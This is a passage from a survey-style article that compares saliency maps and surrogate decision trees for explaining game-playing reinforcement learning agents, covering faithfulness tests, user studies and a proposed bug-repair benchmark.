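Perturbing one small region at a time can miss features that jointly affect the action, such as a sign and a junction when either is enough to make the agent stop. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) instead train a second network, VisionMask, to choose a set of pixels that is enough to produce the agent's action. It outputs a mask for each action, and they replace the pixels outside the mask with the game's background colour. Training rewards masks that lead the agent to the same action, leave nothing informative outside, and cover a small area.

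In six environments, the agent chose its original action in 87.8% to 99.6% of the screens masked by VisionMask. In Super Mario Bros., the figure was 95.9% for VisionMask and 16.9% for both SARFA and the maps of Greydanus and colleagues. The comparison favours VisionMask because it was trained to preserve the action, while the older maps were designed to rank regions.

A high score can also be uninformative. RISE, an older method that averages the effects of many random masks, preserved the action in 80.5% to 92.6% of screens while spreading its saliency almost evenly over the screen. As with fidelity, an agent that nearly always takes the same action will probably take it on many masked screens too.

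Masked screens may also be ones the game never draws. Filling the masked areas with background colour is sensible because it often makes an object look absent, but training could still produce a mask with an odd pattern of holes that happens to trigger the right action. Zuo and colleagues therefore also removed individual objects that their masks highlighted. In one Mario scene, removing a dangerous plant changed the agent's action from moving left to jumping right. This result supports the explanation better than the survey in which more than 89% of responses described the maps as helpful, because people can find a wrong explanation helpful.

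### Adding and removing pixels

Deletion and insertion tests check whether a map ranks pixels correctly. In a deletion test, a researcher removes the most salient pixels first and records how quickly the probability of the agent's action falls. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.9 on a screen with a ball, a paddle and a score. If a map ranks the ball first, the paddle second and the score third, removing them in that order lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.3 and then 0.25, an average of 0.32. If another map ranks them in the opposite order, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25, an average of 0.65. The first map is better because its average is lower. An insertion test starts with a covered screen and uncovers the most salient pixels first, so a higher average is better.

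The results depend heavily on what replaces the missing pixels. Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests on 1,000 states from each of four Atari games, covering the screen with either black pixels or random noise. The table shows how well SARFA's maps and randomly generated maps identified the pixels that made the chosen action look better than the alternatives. Higher scores are better.

| Game | Black: SARFA | Black: random map | Noise: SARFA | Noise: random map |
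|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA scores better than the random maps in all four games with black, but worse in all four with noise. Making SARFA's maps by blurring regions raised its noise scores to 1.12 in Ms. Pac-Man, 0.73 in Frostbite and 1.02 in Space Invaders, but lowered its scores with black to about the level of a random map. The scores also vary a lot between states, so the small differences in the noise columns may not mean much. A good score seems to show mainly that a map predicts how the agent responds to one kind of damage.

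No method was best throughout. SARFA was generally strongest at identifying what favoured an action, while blacking out regions was better at showing what affected the agent's estimate of future reward. The other methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, but none of the inspected SARFA maps did. The score is a good clue to how well a game is going, so a map may highlight it even if it has little to do with the agent's next move.

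VisionMask had the best insertion score in all six of its environments and the best deletion score in five, but some of the margins were small, such as 14.2 against 14.4 for deletion in the shooting game VizDoom. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that insertion and deletion tests are sensitive to the replacement pixels, the size of the patches and the choice of output. It also describes an earlier benchmark that removed salient parts of images and then retrained the classifiers so that they were familiar with the altered images. Several saliency methods did little better than random rankings in that benchmark. Retraining is less useful for explaining a particular agent, because it produces a different agent.

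### Totals for each object

The most encouraging recent results come from comparing many agents and testing the comparison against their behaviour. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of each object's pixels, average it over a fixed set of screens, and track each object's share during training. Because the screens stay the same, any change in the shares must come from the network.

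Researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, the bricks eventually received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and a variant of it, but only about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the two DQN groups lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any group.

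In another experiment, agents played Pong with two balls and could reach only one in each trial. They usually went for the ball with the higher saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. The main differences between groups also appeared with gradient and perturbation maps, so they don't depend on a single way of calculating saliency.

These experiments answer part of Atrey and colleagues' criticism, because they test explanations drawn from the maps by changing the game and measuring what the agents do. They show that saliency can predict which agents a change will harm. But the brick result compares two families of algorithms, which also differ in other ways. The evidence would be stronger if, among agents trained with the same algorithm, those with more saliency on the bricks also lost more reward.

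Maier and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers still have no independent way to check whether a saliency map gives an agent's true reasons. They built their console as a system with known workings for such checks, but have not yet used it to compare saliency methods or study a trained agent. Researchers also continue to interpret maps as pictures of attention. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), for example, compares two kinds of network by how narrowly their gradients concentrate on the screen and describes the narrower pattern as more focused attention. A narrow gradient shows that the network is sensitive to small changes in fewer places, but showing that it ignores the rest of the screen would require changing the game.

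The Pong agents that relied on their opponent show that even an accurate saliency map can leave out how an agent uses an object. Delfosse and colleagues present maps that suggest sensible play and are accurate, since the opponent's paddle did matter. But the maps did not show that the agent was using the opponent's paddle to decide where to move, or that it would miss the ball without that paddle. Adding up saliency by object would probably not have shown this either. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that object totals can obscure relations such as distances, and the decision tree revealed the problem through a distance.

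## How do surrogate policies compare with saliency maps?

A decision tree revealed more about the Pong agents than saliency maps did, but that doesn't mean trees are better explanations in general. A saliency map is computed from the agent itself, whereas a tree is a separate model that may choose different actions.

### One decision, two explanations

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe a suitable decision from Ms. Pac-Man. A neural network agent is moving the player down the maze and can either continue toward a row of pellets or turn left toward a cherry. It keeps going down.

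Suppose the agent estimates that going down is worth 10 points. The estimate falls to 7 when a program paints over the pellets below, and to 9.5 when the program paints over the cherry instead. On an object saliency map, the pellets then have a saliency of 3 and the cherry 0.5.

Suppose a researcher has also trained a decision tree on the agent's recorded games. For this state, the tree tests whether the nearest ghost is at least six squares away and whether there are more pellets below than to the left. Both are true, so it outputs "down".

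| | Tree path | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| What it implies | Whenever both conditions hold, the agent goes down | On this screen, the value of going down depends more on the pellets below than on the cherry |
| Where it applies | Every state that reaches the same leaf | One screen |
| What it requires | Recorded states and actions, and features with names | An agent that can process altered screens, or access to its gradients |
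| What would count against it | States where both conditions hold but the agent turns left | A realistic change to the pellets that has little effect on the agent |
| How it usually fails | The rule fits the recorded games but isn't the agent's | The measurement is right but the reader's interpretation is wrong |

The tree path is a much bigger claim than the saliency map because it covers many states and gives a direction and a threshold. A researcher can therefore check it against thousands of recorded decisions. Even if it matches them, the agent may be following another rule that happens to agree with it.

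*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes some earlier explanations because they defend an action as sensible without showing what led the agent to take it. It proposes taking the reasons from a surrogate tree and keeping only the tests that concern the action's likely consequences, so that the reader isn't overwhelmed. This produces a short explanation tied to a choice, but the choice is still the tree's rather than the agent's.

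The map, by contrast, doesn't show which rule the agent follows or what it would do if more pellets appeared on the left. At least three rules would make the pellets below salient: go where there are more pellets, go to the nearest pellet, or keep going in the same direction while there are pellets ahead.

Which method is possible often depends on how much access we have to the decision-maker. A decision tree can be fitted to a doctor's old records, but those records aren't enough to produce a saliency map. For an agent that plays from images, a saliency map may highlight something that the designer of a tree would have left out of the tree's inputs.

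### Scores that measure different things

A tree's fidelity of 92% can't be ranked against a saliency map's deletion score of 0.32, because fidelity doesn't measure behavior on altered inputs, and a deletion test involves only the agent and doesn't require anyone to predict an action.

Even two tests of the same kind of explanation can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines explanations that score or select the features behind a single output. The paper breaks each test into three parts: the altered inputs that the test compares with the original, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it combines these assessments into one score.

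They rewrite eight published tests in this form. Some check whether the explanation's numbers predict how much the output will change. Others, including deletion tests, check whether the output falls when the marked features are changed. The rest check whether the marked features are enough to keep the output high, or whether the output stays the same when everything else changes.

These tests can conflict. Suppose the Ms. Pac-Man example also has a ghost near the cherry, one explanation marks only the pellets below, another marks only the ghost, and the agent's probability of going down is as follows.

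| What is on the screen | Probability of going down |
|---|---|
| Pellets, ghost and cherry | 0.90 |
| Pellets only | 0.85 |
| Ghost only | 0.60 |
| Ghost and cherry (no pellets) | 0.60 |
| Pellets and cherry (no ghost) | 0.40 |

The pellets do better on a test of whether the marked object is enough, because the probability stays at 0.85 when only they are left. The ghost does better on a deletion test, because removing it lowers the probability by 0.50, compared with 0.30 for the pellets. Both results are correct, because the pellets are enough to attract the agent downwards and the ghost keeps it away from the cherry.

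Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. Even if everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model accurately, a set of marked features is ambiguous. It could mean that the output depends on these features or that they are sufficient for it. The right test therefore depends on what people will use the explanation for.

A US lender must send a rejected applicant a notice giving the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors that account for most of the difference. That comparison seems sensible if the notice is meant to show people where they fell short. An engineer who wants to know how a game agent will respond to a new maze needs a different comparison.

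The framework of Shanklin and colleagues doesn't cover surrogate policies, but dividing fidelity into the same three parts makes the mismatch clear.

| Test | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The surrogate and the agent in the same state | Whether they choose the same action | Average over many states |
| Deletion | The agent's output before and after losing marked regions | How far the output falls | Average over different amounts removed |
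| Infidelity | The agent's output before and after various changes | Squared difference between the predicted and actual change | Average over the changes |

Infidelity comes closest to a common standard for saliency maps and surrogates because it treats the map as a prediction. In the original example, saliencies of 3 and 0.5 imply that removing both the pellets and the cherry will lower the value of going down by 3.5 points. If the value falls by 5, the squared error is 2.25. But the map predicts a change in the agent's numerical output, while a tree predicts only actions.

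### A test that both could take

A fairer comparison would apply the intervention test for surrogates to saliency maps as well. The test would make a specified change to the original state and check whether the explanation predicts the agent's new action. It would report results separately for interventions that change the action and those that don't.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for four changes to the original state. We assume that the tree turns left unless there are more pellets below, and that it moves away from any ghost within six squares.

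| Intervention | Tree's prediction | Prediction from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cherry | Down | Probably down |
| Remove the pellets below | Left | Going down becomes less attractive |
| Add many pellets on the left | Left | None |
| Put a ghost three squares below | Away from the ghost | None |

The surrogate tree always gives a definite answer, which may be wrong. The saliency map supports tentative answers about objects already on the screen. A person has to turn those answers into predicted actions, so the test would measure the person's interpretation as well as the map. It would again need a control group that had only watched the agent.

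The choice of interventions can favour one method. A saliency map made by removing objects already contains the results of those removals, so a test that repeats them would mostly check whether people can read the map. Moving or adding objects is a better test. If the cherry is not among the tree's inputs, the tree predicts that moving the cherry will make no difference, and the test should count that prediction.

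### What people learn from saliency maps

Iyer and colleagues ran part of such a test, without interventions. They asked 40 people to predict the Ms. Pac-Man agent's next move in ten situations. Everyone watched a short video that stopped just before the move. Half then saw the last three frames as screenshots, and the other half saw them as object saliency maps. The groups were almost equally accurate, at 56.5% with screenshots and 58.0% with maps.

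The averages hide some large differences in individual situations. In the cherry example, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down. In another situation, the screenshot group did significantly better. Maps may be most useful when an agent's priorities differ from a person's. The maps also left out the walls and didn't identify the objects, both of which the screenshot group could see. A third group given both the map and the screenshot would have shown whether the map adds anything.

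In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations help people understand an agent's overall approach. They had 124 people with no background in AI watch an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas each turn. One group saw saliency maps. Another saw reward bars, which split the agent's expected reward for each action into types, such as damaging an enemy or losing a city. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

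At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Scores also differed significantly between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who didn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086).

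The reward bars helped people notice that the agent expected penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking enemies. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars. There is weaker evidence that saliency maps helped people notice a different pattern, that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. Fifteen people mentioned this, and ten of them had seen maps. But about half of all participants saw maps, so at least ten of the fifteen would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

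Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted the agent's choice least accurately and people with neither did best. Some participants said they struggled to combine all the information. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of this work, describes the mental effort required by the combined explanation as disproportionately high.

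A saliency map also reveals little if it comes from an uninformative moment. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 134 people five short clips of each. The clips were either random or selected for moments when the agent valued its best action much more than the next best. Half of the participants saw the clips with saliency maps overlaid. All participants then chose the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and picked the better player from each pair of agents.

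| Measure | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for choosing objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent identified | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Selecting the clips mattered more than adding maps. None of the improvements from maps was statistically significant, although two came close. With random clips, people who saw maps were better at identifying the stronger agent (p = 0.062), and with selected clips, they wrote better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088). But adding maps to random clips halved the score for choosing objects. The researchers tested only for improvements, but a drop this large suggests the maps may have distracted people.

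Many participants seem to have ignored the maps, since fewer than a third of the written justifications mentioned them. In a later summary of the study, Huber and colleagues quote a participant who did not know whether it was better for an AI to look around the board or focus on a small area. The participant could not have learned this from the maps, because they don't show how attention to an area affects the agent's play.

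The most discouraging result comes from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as soon as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision.

| Explanation | Goals identified correctly |
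|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map made with SARFA | 22.5% |

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. For all four goals, the most common answer from people who saw a saliency map was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, they most often said it was trying to eat dots.

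This test requires information that a saliency map isn't designed to provide. SARFA, the method of Puri and colleagues, marks what supports the next action, and agents with different goals may respond to the same ghost for opposite reasons. But participants did not recognise this limit. They were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right.

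The evidence for saliency maps is better when the location of a feature fully answers the question. In the Breakout study by Greydanus and colleagues, the students who watched the networks only had to notice that one relied on the hint pixels. For questions about what an agent is trying to achieve, information about rewards seems more useful. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained extra models to track how each source of reward influences an agent. People given explanations based on these models predicted the agent's actions better than people given other standard explanations.

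### Few direct comparisons

None of these studies included a surrogate policy, and few studies test a surrogate and a saliency map on the same agent. Weak results for maps therefore don't show that people would have done better with a tree. In most user studies of trees, people predict the tree's action rather than the agent's, so the results don't show how well a tree helps people predict the agent.

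*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) comes close to comparing surrogate policies with saliency maps. Participants directed a simulated car through a city and received suggested turns, with explanations in the form of text, a decision tree or a map of important features. Some explanations were deliberately poor, such as one that gave the radio station as the reason to turn left. Participants were better at spotting bad suggestions when the system chose a format by balancing their preferences against their performance than when it followed their preferences alone. The study tested how to match formats to people, so it doesn't show whether a tree or a map describes an agent more accurately.

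Qian and colleagues produced both feature attributions and surrogates for the same agents, but their user study tested only the surrogates. Delfosse and colleagues' work on Pong is more informative because changes to the game confirmed the rule suggested by the tree. But it is a single case, and the researchers supplied the distance between the paddles as one of the tree's inputs. A tree without that input could not have expressed the rule.

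### A planned benchmark based on repairs

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark called EvalXRL that could compare the two methods directly. It gives a faulty agent and one explanation method to a coder, which is a language model that can read the source code, run experiments and retrain the agent. The coder can use the explanation method repeatedly as its ideas about the fault change. The repair score is

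score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken),

where P is the agent's performance. The benchmark limits the score to between 0 and 1. If the broken agent earns 20 points, a healthy one earns 100 and the repaired one earns 60, the score is 0.5. If the coder reaches 0.4 without any explanation, the explanation method gets credit for only 0.1. In another control condition, the coder receives a plain description of the fault, which gives a rough idea of the best result an explanation could achieve.

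One planned environment is a 6 × 6 grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. In one version, the fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which gives later rewards much less weight. A large treasure two steps farther away than a small one is then worth only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 times as much, so the agent goes for the small one. In another version, training limits every reward to 1 point, so both kinds of treasure give the same reward and the agent again goes for the closer one.

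A tree for either agent might contain the rule "go to the nearest treasure", and a map might mark the small treasure. Both would describe the behaviour correctly without identifying the fault. Moving the large treasure to just one step farther away than the small one would distinguish the two agents. The first would then value the large treasure at 3 points and go for it, while the second would still choose the small one. (This ignores any treasures collected afterwards.) A coder that can ask for new explanations after each change has a better chance of finding the fault than one that receives a single tree or map.

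EvalXRL sets out a design and some hypotheses but has no results yet, and a pilot is the next step. Saliency maps and VIPER's trees are among the seven planned methods, but the first round will include only three or four. If the researchers follow the order of their list, that round could include saliency maps but would leave out the trees.

The benchmark's results may not carry over to people, because a language model may find a tree written as text easier to use than a heatmap, whereas a person might not. Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about 12 human programmers to check for this. The score also depends on the documentation that comes with each method, and the coder may fix a fault by reading the code without understanding the agent's behaviour. Still, the benchmark could detect harmful explanations. The researchers expect at least one method to lead to worse repairs than no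 explanation, probably by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

### Using a map to find a rule and an intervention to test it

Saliency maps and surrogate policies are more useful together than as alternatives. A saliency map can suggest which features affect the agent, a surrogate can express their effect as a rule, and an intervention can test whether the agent follows that rule.

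For the Ms. Pac-Man agent, a researcher would start by making saliency maps for many screens. If ghosts are often salient but the surrogate has no input for them, the researcher would add one before relying on its rules. The researcher would then train the surrogate and read its rule for the cherry example, which is to go where there are more pellets. The map is equally consistent with going to the nearest pellet or continuing while there are pellets ahead, so the researcher would next look for changes to the screen that make these rules predict different moves.

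Suppose eight pellets lie in a row below, starting one square away, and two lie to the left, starting three squares away. Two interventions are enough.

| Rule | Add ten pellets at the far left | Remove the three closest pellets below |
|---|---|---|
| Go where there are more pellets | Left | Down |
| Go to the nearest pellet | Down | Left |
| Continue while there are pellets ahead | Down | Down |

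If the agent goes left only after the first change, the result supports the surrogate's rule. If it goes left only after the second, the surrogate has the right feature but the wrong rule. If it goes left both times, all three rules are wrong. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers had skipped this kind of test for nearly all the claims they drew from saliency maps.

A program can also search for useful changes. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, train a network to alter a screen as little as possible while making the agent choose a different action. In one example, Ms. Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest route to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to recognise the route. On an altered screen without the ghost, it takes the shortest route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost. Generated screens can contain details that the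 game would never draw, so repeating the change in the game itself is safer where possible.

That result still doesn't show how close a ghost has to be before the agent changes its route. A surrogate can provide a specific distance, such as six squares, and the researcher can test it by placing ghosts five and seven squares away in many different mazes. If the agent's behaviour changes at nine squares instead, the researcher can add these cases to the training data and fit the surrogate again. The researcher then needs to test the new surrogate on interventions that weren't used to correct it.
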